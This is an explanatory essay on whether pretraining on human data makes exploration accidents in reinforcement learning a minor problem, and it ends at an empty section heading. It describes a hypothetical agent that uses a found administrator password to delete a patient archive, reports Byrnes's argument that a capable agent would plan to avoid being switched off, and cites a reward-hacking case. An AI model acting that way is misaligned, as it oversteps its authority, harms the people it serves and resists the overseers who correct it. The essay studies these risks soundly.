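# Does pretraining on human data make exploration accidents a minor problem?

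## Exploration, demonstrations and what was proposed in 2016

An exploration accident is harm that a learning machine causes by taking an action whose consequences it did not understand well. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An error in a video game only loses points, but an error in flying a real helicopter can destroy it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed several remedies, including starting the program from records of experts doing the task, so that it would have less to find out for itself. Developers now train the leading AI models on an enormous amount of mostly human writing before any reinforcement learning begins, which looks much like that remedy on a scale nobody had in mind in 2016. People disagree about whether this has made exploration accidents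 a minor problem.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. The environment changes, and the cycle repeats. The agent chooses each action by following a rule called its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. Training adjusts the network to increase total reward.

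A robot that cleans an office, for example, observes the room through its cameras and acts by moving its wheels and arms. It might earn a point for every mess it removes. Nobody programs how it mops. The robot tries some way of mopping, and the training procedure makes the movements that earned more points more likely next time.

This only works if the robot sometimes tries actions other than the one that has earned the most reward. A robot that discovers that a dry mop removes half of a coffee stain could keep dry-mopping forever and never learn that water works better. Using the best-known action is called exploitation, and trying others is called exploration. In the simplest method for combining them, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks a random action on a fixed share of steps and takes the best-known action on the rest.

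Suppose the robot acts at random on 10% of 1,000 steps, and that 1 in 20 of the actions it might pick at random does harm (a wet mop in an electrical outlet, say). The expected number of harmful actions is

$$1000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 5,$$

and the chance of getting through the whole run without one is

$$(1 - 0.10 \times 0.05)^{1000} = 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.007,$$

which is under 1%. If the first harmful action also wrecks the robot, it lasts 200 steps on average.

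Reducing the robot's randomness makes harmful actions rarer but slows exploration by the same factor. If the robot acts randomly on 1% of its steps instead of 10%, it takes an average of 0.5 harmful actions per 1,000 steps and still has about a 39% chance of taking at least one. It also tries only ten random actions in that time, so it needs ten times as many steps to explore as much, and the average harm per random action stays the same. It would be better to lower the share of random actions that are harmful, which is 1 in 20. If some prior knowledge cut that share to 1 in 2,000, the robot could keep experimenting on 10% of its steps and would have about a 95% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a harmful action. Uniform random choice can't lower the share because it is as likely to pick the outlet as the bucket.

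Other exploration methods can be worse. R-max, an older algorithm, assumes that any action the agent hasn't tried enough earns the maximum reward, so the agent seeks those actions out. A cleaning robot using R-max would sooner or later put the wet mop in the outlet on purpose. Policy-gradient methods, the family behind most reinforcement learning on language models, need no separate rule for exploring because the agent draws each action at random from the probabilities in its own policy. What it tries therefore depends heavily on the probabilities it starts with.

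"Exploration" can mean acting to learn about the environment or acting without knowing well what will happen. A robot whose policy no longer changes does not explore in the first sense, but it can still explore in the second, for example by pressing an unlabelled switch. Harm from either kind of exploration counts as an exploration accident.

### Safe exploration in the 2016 paper

Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to move discussion of AI accidents away from superintelligence and towards problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They chose five problems. Two of them, negative side effects and reward hacking, arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. In a third, safe exploration, the objective may be sound and the agent would behave well if its beliefs were correct, but it acts on too little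 information. The example of the cleaning robot comes from this paper. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

Amodei and colleagues use "exploration" in both senses. They first describe it as taking actions that look less than ideal on current information but help the agent learn. They then say it is dangerous because it involves "taking actions whose consequences the agent doesn't understand well." In an Atari game, there is a limit to how bad those consequences can be. In the physical world, a bad choice may destroy the agent or leave it in a state it can't get out of, and they mention helicopters flying into the ground and industrial control systems going wrong. They note that epsilon-greedy and R-max do nothing to avoid such outcomes.

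More sophisticated methods explore *coherently*, which means the agent adopts a different policy and follows it for a while, whereas epsilon-greedy only inserts occasional random actions. This helps when a discovery depends on a long sequence of actions. If it takes ten particular moves in a row, with four to choose from each time, random choice finds the sequence about once in a million attempts. But Amodei and colleagues warn that a bad policy followed consistently "may be more insidious than mere random actions." A cleaning robot that reaches for the wrong bottle once will probably correct itself on the next step, but one that tries bleach for a week will damage a lot of carpet. They support the warning with reasoning, not an experiment. The reasoning seems to apply with some force to any agent that starts out competent, because such an agent's experiments are coherent whether or not anybody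 designed them to be.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that it should often be possible to predict which actions are dangerous without knowing much about the environment. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. At the time, engineers usually wrote such predictions in by hand. They could program a helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, but neither is likely to be true of an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

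For a more principled approach Amodei and colleagues sketch six lines of research. Demonstrations are one. The other five are these:

- Risk-sensitive criteria replace average total reward with a goal that gives more weight to rare disasters, for instance by optimising the worst case or penalising variance.
- Simulated exploration moves as much of the trial and error as possible into a simulator, after which the agent acts more conservatively in the real world.
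- Bounded exploration gives the agent free rein inside a region where even its worst action is recoverable, like a quadcopter well above the ground.
- Trusted policy oversight allows only those actions from which a policy that people already trust could recover, so that a dive is fine if the aircraft can still pull out.
- Human oversight refers risky actions to a person, and runs into trouble when the agent explores too often or too fast for anyone to keep up.

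### What the demonstration remedy promises

The passage on demonstrations is four sentences long and makes two separate promises.

The stronger claim is that developers "may be able to avoid the need for exploration altogether." An agent explores to find the states it must pass through to perform well. A record of an expert's behaviour already contains those states, so an agent that has the record does not, in principle, need to search for them. The techniques Amodei and colleagues name are inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert seems to be pursuing from the expert's behaviour, and apprenticeship learning, which aims to match the expert's performance from examples.

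The weaker promise is that even if the agent has more to learn after the demonstrations, they can supply a baseline policy, and "exploration away from the baseline policy can be limited in magnitude." The cleaning robot would still try some random steps, which would be removed entirely under the strong promise. It would stay close to what a good cleaner would do, in the hope that fewer of its experiments end at the electrical outlet.

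Amodei and colleagues hedge both promises, using "may" for the stronger and "could" for the weaker. They have in mind expert trajectories, near-optimal behaviour and "a small set of demonstrations." A few dozen recordings of a skilled cleaner at work would be an example. Such recordings show safe behaviour but not what happens when someone departs from it. A skilled cleaner never puts a wet mop in an outlet, so the recordings contain no instance of that mistake and no hint of its consequences. The tiger book doesn't have this gap, because a book can describe an accident.

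Amodei and colleagues also don't specify a unit for "magnitude". Researchers now often use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, but a small change in probabilities can have large consequences. A cleaning robot mopping along the skirting board, for example, may only have to move its mop a few inches to hit an electrical outlet.

The simplest way to turn recordings into a baseline policy is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. Given $N$ recorded pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the demonstrator's action $a_i$, training minimises

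$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy, with network weights $\theta$, gives to that action in that situation. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on what the demonstrator actually did. The agent takes no actions of its own during this training, so it can't have an accident during it either.

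Researchers have included more than copying an expert in the use of demonstrations. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), whose list of approaches draws on the 2016 paper, also puts asking an expert for help under this heading. The agent might ask when it sees a high probability of a very low reward, or when its current state is unlike any it knows. In some versions, the teacher decides when to step in. Unlike copying, which developers can finish before the agent acts, help requires someone to be present while it acts.

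### How a current model is made

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses most of the computing power. The network is given text from the web, books, scientific papers and computer code, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The formula is the same as for behaviour cloning, where the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the writer of the text is the demonstrator. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published its whole procedure in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 33 trillion for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

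Some of this data is not strictly human. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining text synthetically, and Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models, alongside public web pages and private datasets, in the training data for Claude Opus 5. Synthetic text derives from human writing indirectly. Many developers also add a middle stage of training that includes records of agents at work, so the data is no longer all prose about the world. The K2 Team mixed in such records during a further 1.9 trillion tokens of training, so its model was trained on examples of tool use before it used any tools itself.

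*Instruction training*, or supervised fine-tuning, turns a text predictor into a model that answers requests. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model on them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the method as using the same next-token loss as pretraining. This is also behaviour cloning, but on a far smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, and it is the stage of training most like the demonstrations proposed in 2016.

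The model then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks, often with tools. For example, it might be asked to fix a faulty program. It writes a command, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) runs the command and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*. A verifier then scores the result, for instance by running the program's tests, and training makes the choices in successful rollouts more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes this process as two separate workloads, a generator that produces rollouts from the model and a trainer that updates the model on them.

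This stage starts from a policy called the *base policy*, and the habits of action that policy learned from all the earlier text are called the *pretrained prior*. Developers order the later stages differently. DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate specialist for each domain, applies reinforcement learning to it, and then distils the specialists into one model. The K2 Team runs reinforcement learning on its largest model straight after the middle stage and fine-tunes on demonstrations last, to fix any remaining gaps.

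This training involves a great deal of trial and error. Xiaomi trained its coding agent on rollouts in about 120,000 environments, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and the *GLM-5* (2026) team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University built its training system for "massive-scale exploration of agent trajectories." Imitation can still take up most of the training time, however. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report about 47 days of base training for their 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 days for everything afterwards, including fine-tuning. Training time is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes, since a short period of reinforcement learning can change a policy a lot.

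Current practice starts from a baseline policy, as the 2016 passage suggested, but also involves a great deal of exploration away from it. It also applies a second remedy from the same list, simulated exploration. Rollouts take place largely in sandboxes and with simulated users, where deleting a file does no real damage. This makes it harder to credit the pretrained prior for how few accidents occur in training, because a model with no prior could also delete files in a sandbox without harming anyone.

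## The argument step by step, and five kinds of accident

Nobody appears to have set out in print the whole case that pretraining has made exploration accidents a minor problem. Researchers have published parts of it, mostly while discussing something else. The nearest thing to a statement is half a sentence in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, who write that strong priors from human data "reduced the reliance on exploration". They are explaining why certain research methods fell out of use, and they don't connect the point to accidents. Assembled from such parts, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

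1. Human data contains a vast number of demonstrations and descriptions of sensible action.
2. Pretraining turns that data into a policy.
3. Reinforcement learning draws its trials from that policy and not from random actions.
4. Training moves the policy only a small distance from where it started.
5. Therefore harmful trials are rare.

### From human data to rare accidents

Premise 1 is hard to dispute for programming or office work. People have published many working programs, along with instructions and complaints about what went wrong. They have published much less about how hard to grip an egg, because people who can do it don't need to write it down. Robot studies are therefore a good place to look for the premise's limits.

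Premise 2 requires human data to shape what a model does as well as what it can say, because a model that can explain why a command is dangerous might still run it. Relevant evidence comes from tests that give an agent the chance to break something and from experiments that compare learners with and without demonstrations.

The AI researcher Shunyu Yao makes the most enthusiastic case for premise 2 in *The Second Half* (2025), suggesting that the prior may matter more in reinforcement learning than the algorithm or the environment. OpenAI once tried to turn the whole internet into a training environment. Its agents learned to play the video game Dota but came nowhere near using a web browser, and Yao thinks the missing piece was language pretraining. But Yao's own first attempt, a 2019 agent built on the early language model GPT-2 to play text adventures, needed millions of steps to improve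 at a single game and couldn't carry anything over to the next.

Yao's explanation is that the agent could act but couldn't think first. If an agent can write to itself that the dungeon is dangerous, that it has no weapon and that a locked chest may contain one, it can use what people have written about dungeons. Yao is interested in performance, but thinking first also matters for safety, because a thought has no direct effect on the outside world. An agent can come up with a terrible plan and drop it without causing any harm. Epsilon-greedy exploration has no stage in which the agent can reject a plan before acting on it.

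Premise 3 follows almost directly from how the training works. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) calls reinforcement learning *on-policy* because the model learns from text it has generated itself. If the base policy puts nearly all its probability on sensible actions, nearly all the trials will be sensible. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives the example of a model writing mathematical proofs, whose prior includes knowledge of what a syntactically valid proof looks like, so it doesn't waste attempts on gibberish. But the paper also notes that these methods have no explicit mechanism for promoting novelty, so they are unlikely to find a new and correct proof by chance. A prior that rules out most foolish actions may also rule out good ones that nobody has thought of. How much this matters depends on *coverage*, the probability the base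 policy gives to the behaviour a task needs.

Premise 4 is the weakest of the four, because developers have reasons to want it false. Jason Wei, another AI researcher, writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is useful for getting a model to succeed some of the time. He says researchers generally avoid it after that, because the model's strengths differ from those of humans and it does best by learning from its own attempts. On his account, developers want the policy to move away from the human data. Measurements of how far it moves are therefore relevant to the premise, as are proofs about what a policy can do at a given distance from that data.

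There is also a way to make a prior protective without requiring the agent to stay near it. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give a robot a conservative policy to fall back on. Before each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, their algorithm checks that

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the harm so far, and $d$ is the total harm that the designers will tolerate. $Q$ is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the robot takes the action and follows the conservative policy from then on. The factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, gives later harm less weight. If the sum stays under $d$, the robot can take the action, however much it differs from what the conservative policy would do. Otherwise the conservative policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps harm within the limit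 in every training episode.

The proof assumes that the conservative policy is already safe in every version of the environment that fits the agent's initial knowledge. Nobody has shown this for a language model, and ordinary reinforcement learning on language models has no such check. The argument from pretraining rests on the hope that a prior that is probably sensible will give a similar benefit without the check.

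Finally, the conclusion is about the rate of accidents, and a long training run can contain many accidents even at a low rate. The cleaning robot that acted at random on a tenth of its steps took 5 harmful actions in every 1,000. If a pretrained agent were a thousand times safer, it would take 5 in every million, or about 5,000 in a training run of a billion actions. At 100 actions per attempt, a developer with Xiaomi's 120,000 environments would reach a billion actions after about 80 attempts at each. Those 5,000 harmful actions may not hurt anyone in a sandbox, but in ordinary use the rate has to be very low for the total to be small.

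### How far the comparison with 2016 holds

The 2016 proposal was meant for recordings of experts acting, but pretraining data is mostly text about actions. Someone who writes a guide to mopping is demonstrating how to write a guide, and the guide doesn't record how the mop moved or what happened to the floor.

This gap is smaller than it sounds for an agent that acts by producing text, because pretraining turns what the model reads directly into what it writes. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, calls this a magical transmutation in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), because nothing like it happens in people. Seeing someone skateboard doesn't send commands to your own legs. Commands that people typed and published are fairly direct demonstrations for an agent that works by typing commands, but an agent that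 works by moving an arm needs some other way to get from words to motion.

Even for typed commands, published examples often leave out the result. A forum answer may recommend a command without any record of what happened when someone else ran it. However, text has the advantage of including accounts of disasters.

The second difference is skill. Amodei and colleagues wanted near-optimal behaviour, while the authors of the web range from experts to people who are confidently wrong. The behaviour-cloning loss is lowest when the policy matches the data exactly:

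$$\pi(a \mid s) = \text{the share of authors who did } a \text{ in situation } s.$$

If 3 in 100 people who answer questions about a full disk recommend something that destroys data, a perfect imitator will do the same 3% of the time. Later training on chosen responses should push that share down, but nothing in pretraining alone would. Some errors are also common to nearly everyone. Silver and Sutton remark that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits, and training only on the best authors of the period wouldn't have helped much.

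Some of the data also shows people doing harm on purpose. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) notes that training on all available text inevitably brings in unsafe material, but that simply filtering it out can leave the model unable to handle unsafe inputs. For example, an account of how an attacker wiped a company's servers demonstrates bad conduct, but it also teaches the model what wiping a server looks like and why people object to it.

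### Acting to learn and acting without understanding

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent deletes a folder of old photographs because it wrongly assumes they are backed up. Was this an exploration accident?

The deletion wasn't exploration if exploration means acting in order to learn. The agent gained no information from it and wasn't looking for any. It took the action that seemed best, which is exploitation. But if exploration means acting without knowing well what will happen, the deletion is a clear case.

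Whether pretraining makes exploration accidents a minor problem depends heavily on which meaning we choose. On the first meaning, an agent in ordinary use explores mainly when it opens files or tries out commands to see what they do, and a pretrained agent seldom needs to try anything wild. Exploration accidents would then be a minor problem almost by definition. The lost photographs would count as a different kind of problem, perhaps a failure of robustness to distributional change, which the 2016 paper listed separately. That category covers systems that badly misunderstand an unfamiliar situation. On the second meaning, every deletion an agent makes in ignorance counts against the argument, and users have reported real ones. The 2016 paper uses the word both ways, so the second meaning is a fair reading.

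Reducing exploration in the first sense can also cause accidents in the second. An agent that checks for a backup before it deletes anything is acting to learn, and that check would have saved the photographs. A prior that makes an agent confident enough to skip the check would reduce this exploration and cause accidents.

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about a related question in 2019 and 2020. Shah separated exploration across episodes from exploration within them. Across episodes, a human-designed algorithm varies the agent's behaviour so that training has something to learn from. Within an episode, the policy itself gathers information it needs, as when OpenAI's Dota agent went to check a monster's health in the current game. Shah said that machine learning researchers use "safe exploration" to mean that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident.

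Hubinger thought this definition was flawed. If an accident is something the model did not intend, avoiding accidents is just part of competence, and developers will work on that anyway. If it is anything the training objective would penalise, every failure to generalise counts as an accident. Hubinger preferred to define safe exploration as making exploration across episodes less harmful. Shah replied that the usual definition makes sense for an engineer who wants to train a self-driving car without a single collision. Shah agreed that it suits very powerful systems poorly, but didn't want safety researchers to give an established term a second meaning.

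Hubinger would call the loss of the photographs a failure of capability that better models should fix, while the engineer would call it an accident whatever the model believed. The engineer's view seems more useful here because the user has lost the photographs either way.

Hubinger also argued that when a single learned policy both explores and exploits, engineers can't assess the safety of the two separately, as they can with epsilon-greedy exploration, where exploring means occasionally taking a random action. This point fits current models well. He also worried that a model with a goal of its own would explore in ways that serve that goal rather than in ways that reveal the goal to be wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly distinguishes exploring what to do from exploring why to do it, and argues that reward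 provides much less information about the second. The argument from pretraining, as usually understood, is only about what the agent does.

### Five kinds of accident

An agent could delete the same file for very different reasons, and the pretrained prior should help with some much more than others. For example, a dental practice might ask the agent that looks after its computers to free 200 gigabytes of disk space.

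A *random blunder* is a harmful action picked by chance, without regard to its effects. For example, an agent means to delete a temporary folder, but it samples a very improbable character while writing the command and deletes the folder above it instead. An agent without pretraining would make such blunders constantly, if it could write valid commands at all. If the argument is right, pretraining removes nearly all of them. Some may remain, because a language model still normally samples its tokens at random, and improbable ones come up occasionally over billions of draws.

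A *known-hazard mistake* is a harmful action whose danger people have written about or shown. For example, an agent deletes a large folder of database logs as clutter, although manuals warn that some databases need their logs to recover from a crash. The argument predicts a big reduction in these mistakes too. The reduction should be largest where warnings are common, and it should grow as models learn more from their data. If agents often made these mistakes even though they could explain the danger when asked, we would have good reason to doubt premise 2.

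In a *misread situation*, the action would be reasonable if the agent's belief about the local facts were true. For example, the agent deletes a second copy of the X-ray archive because it believes the first copy is intact, but the first copy became corrupted last month. The agent could not have learned this from reading about dentistry or disks. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general criticism that a language model used as a fixed policy is blind to facts specific to its environment. By this argument, pretraining should therefore have little direct benefit here. It may help indirectly, since careful people write about checking their backups and a model could pick up the habit. In that case, accidents of this kind should become less common when the agent can easily check the facts and stay common when it can't.

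An *unfamiliar hazard* is a danger that human data does not describe, or describes too rarely for a model to learn it. For example, the practice's custom-made appointment program cancels every booking if a certain temporary file disappears, and the agent deletes that file. Premise 1 fails here, so the argument gives no reason to expect protection beyond any general caution about unfamiliar software that the model has learned. Such accidents should make up a growing share of the total as agents work in more settings that people haven't written about.

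*Purposeful overreach* is a harmful action that the agent deliberately takes because it helps finish the task. Suppose the agent, still 40 gigabytes short, finds an administrator's password in a settings file, uses it to unlock the archive of former patients, and deletes the archive. If it fully understood what it was doing, this isn't an exploration accident in either sense and has more in common with reward hacking. But agents rarely understand everything, and people who report such cases can seldom tell how much the agent knew. The argument gives reason to expect restraint only to the extent that people show restraint in the human data and premise 4 holds. Reinforcement learning that rewards finishing the task, without penalizing how the agent does it, makes restraint less likely.

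The argument is therefore strong for the first two kinds of accident. Whether exploration accidents overall have become a minor problem depends on how much of the remaining harm comes from the other three.

### Who holds what

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini come closest to defending the argument's optimism. In a 2023 essay they compare traditional reinforcement learning agents with *language agents*, which use a language model to reason and keep their beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary text. In one of their examples, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent would take the instruction in English and know from common sense that flipping the brick is not stacking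 it. They think language agents might cut the risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe from about 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more modest assumptions.

The essay is about agents pursuing the wrong goal and hardly mentions exploration, so it supports premise 2 more than the conclusion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, which would give developers an incentive to spend more on reinforcement learning. They were thinking of a model whose weights stay fixed while the agent works. Developers have since trained the language models themselves with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the comparison is less clear-cut than it was in 2023.

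Silver and Sutton accept that human data reduced the need to explore, but they regard this as a temporary phase with a drawback, since an agent that only imitates can't discover anything its teachers didn't know. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They expect agents to learn over years from streams of real-world experience, and they want exploration methods that find behaviours "radically different from human priors". In a talk in Heidelberg, Silver compared the new approach to a baby exploring its world, according to Physics World.

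This amounts to a forecast that premise 4 will stop being true. Silver and Sutton admit that some risks will rise, because people will have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. They also claim a safety benefit, because an agent that keeps learning could notice that hardware has failed and work around it, or see that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. If they are right, learning from experience would make agents misread situations less often, a problem that human data does little to prevent. It would presumably also expose agents to unfamiliar hazards more often. AlphaProof's record can't show which effect is larger, because a wrong step in a formal proof harms nobody.

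Byrnes agrees with the forecast but not with the reassurance. He thinks today's language models behave fairly decently because they inherit their tendencies from humans, and that agents trained mainly by experience would lose those tendencies. He also doubts that people could go on correcting such agents by trial and error. Researchers now train an agent, switch it off when it misbehaves and change something, but a good enough planner would foresee being switched off and plan to avoid it. Of the five kinds of accident, his concern is purposeful overreach, which could make an agent dangerous even if it never made a random blunder.

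In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes presents this as a dilemma. He sees only two practical ways an AI could do impressive things. It could imitate people, or it could search for actions that bring about the results it wants. If language models keep relying on imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI will. If they stop relying on it, they will lose what made them safe. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as it learns to pursue results. Byrnes answered that over a long enough period of learning without people, the influence of pretraining "would get diluted away". He was imagining language models shut in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, so his answer leaves open how much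 dilution happens in current training.

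## Proofs about imitation and about staying close to it

Mathematicians can test two premises of the argument from pretraining. Premise 2 is that training on human data produces a sensible policy, and there are theorems about how much worse a copied policy can be than the original. Premise 4 is that reinforcement learning then moves the policy only a small distance. How much this protects against exploration accidents depends heavily on how we measure distance.

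### How a small copying error grows

Suppose a policy trained by behaviour cloning picks a wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations its demonstrators encountered, and a task takes $T$ steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about $T\epsilon$ of them per task on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the expected number of mistakes can instead grow with the square of the task length.

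At each step the agent has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first slip. The slip may take it into a state that no demonstrator ever visited, where its training is no guide, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong as well. A first slip at step $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

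which is within the limit of $T^2\epsilon$ that Ross and Bagnell proved. A cleaning robot that errs in 1 of 10,000 familiar situations would make 0.01 mistakes in a 100-step task if mistakes had no after-effects, and up to 0.5 if they compound. In a 1,000-step task the figures are 0.1 and 50. For example, the robot might knock over its bucket and face a flooded floor, which no recording of a skilled cleaner shows.

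*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then performs the task, and the expert marks what they would have done in each state it reached. The learner adds these corrections to the dataset, retrains on all of it, and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, the dataset covers the states that the learner's mistakes lead to.

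With this method, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in states the learner itself reaches. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover in a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. If the mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$.

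DAgger therefore helps least with the most serious accidents. It also requires the agent to make mistakes during training so that it can learn to recover from them. Ross and colleagues tested it in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm. On a real robot, the early rounds would bring back some of the trial and error that developers use demonstrations to avoid, although the expert can control the robot part of the time.

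### When the growth disappears

Many researchers took quadratic growth to be a basic flaw of cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often disappears when training uses the logarithmic loss, which is the loss used in pretraining. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the copy falls short of the expert's average total reward by no more than

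$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded rollouts, $R$ is the largest total reward a rollout can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The formula doesn't include the number of steps.

The proof compares whole rollouts instead of single steps. Until the copy first departs from what the expert would do, both have been through the same states. The chance that the copy ever departs is therefore the same whether we let the copy act, or watch the expert act and ask at each step what the copy would have done. Training controls this chance in the second case, and so also in the first, and a departure can lower the total reward by at most $R$. Ross and Bagnell's theorem remains true, but it starts from the error rate per step. The logarithmic loss controls the chance of an error anywhere in the rollout, which is more useful to know.

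The result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it has a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth can come back. It can also come back if the reward builds up step by step and the demonstrators vary in what they do, as people who write on the web do.

For rare disasters, the theory is more encouraging. If we score a rollout 0 when it ends in catastrophe and 1 otherwise, then $R$ is 1 however long the task is. When demonstrators vary in their behavior, Foster and colleagues' bound depends on how much the demonstrators' total reward varies. That variation is small for people who almost never cause a catastrophe, because they score 1 almost every time. But the formula can't give a useful accident rate for a network with billions of weights, because $|\Pi|$ is enormous.

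The condition that the learner can represent the expert is also doubtful for a model of everything people have written. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when this condition fails. Even if some available model closely matches the demonstrators, next-token prediction may produce another whose squared error is larger by a factor that grows with the length of the text. They proved that every training objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem. Other methods avoid it in principle but take an impractical amount of computation.

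Copying an expert is even harder for a robot than for a language agent, which picks each token from a finite list. A robot picks joint angles or forces from a continuous range, so it can't match the expert's choice exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error of a simple, smooth copy can grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that damps out disturbances. In a system that amplifies disturbances, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this exponential growth.

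These are worst cases. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot, the error did not grow with task length. Simchowitz and colleagues found ways around their own result, such as committing the robot to several actions at a time or collecting demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both ideas.

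Premise 2 therefore looks fairly sound for typed commands and weaker for movement. However, all these theorems only compare the copy with its demonstrators, who may be careless themselves.

### The KL penalty

Developers can hold a trained policy near the base policy by penalizing its KL divergence. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the base policy produces a complete rollout $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the same for the trained policy, the divergence is

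$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

For each rollout, the logarithm measures how many times likelier it has become, and the sum averages this over the rollouts that the trained policy produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If a cleaning robot used to pick the wet mop half the time and now picks it 90% of the time, it has moved

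$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

If the trained policy sometimes did something the base policy never does, the divergence would be infinite. But a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so keeping the divergence finite doesn't rule anything out completely.

Training with the penalty maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

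where $r(x)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the price of a nat. If $\beta$ is 0.1, moving one nat away from the base policy is only worthwhile if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy for this objective is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the strength of new evidence. The base policy is the prior, and the reward is the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would ignore the prior and produce only the highest-scoring outputs.

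On this reading, the prior protects people only when catastrophic behavior doesn't score too much higher than other behavior. Suppose the base policy causes a catastrophe in one rollout in a million, and catastrophic rollouts score one point more than all the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, the update multiplies the odds of catastrophe by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the rate rises to 2.2%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it rises to 99.8%. If catastrophic rollouts score no better than others, the rate doesn't rise. The penalty therefore matters mainly for harm that increases the reward, such as purposeful overreach, or a shortcut whose danger isn't reflected in the reward.

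### What one nat allows

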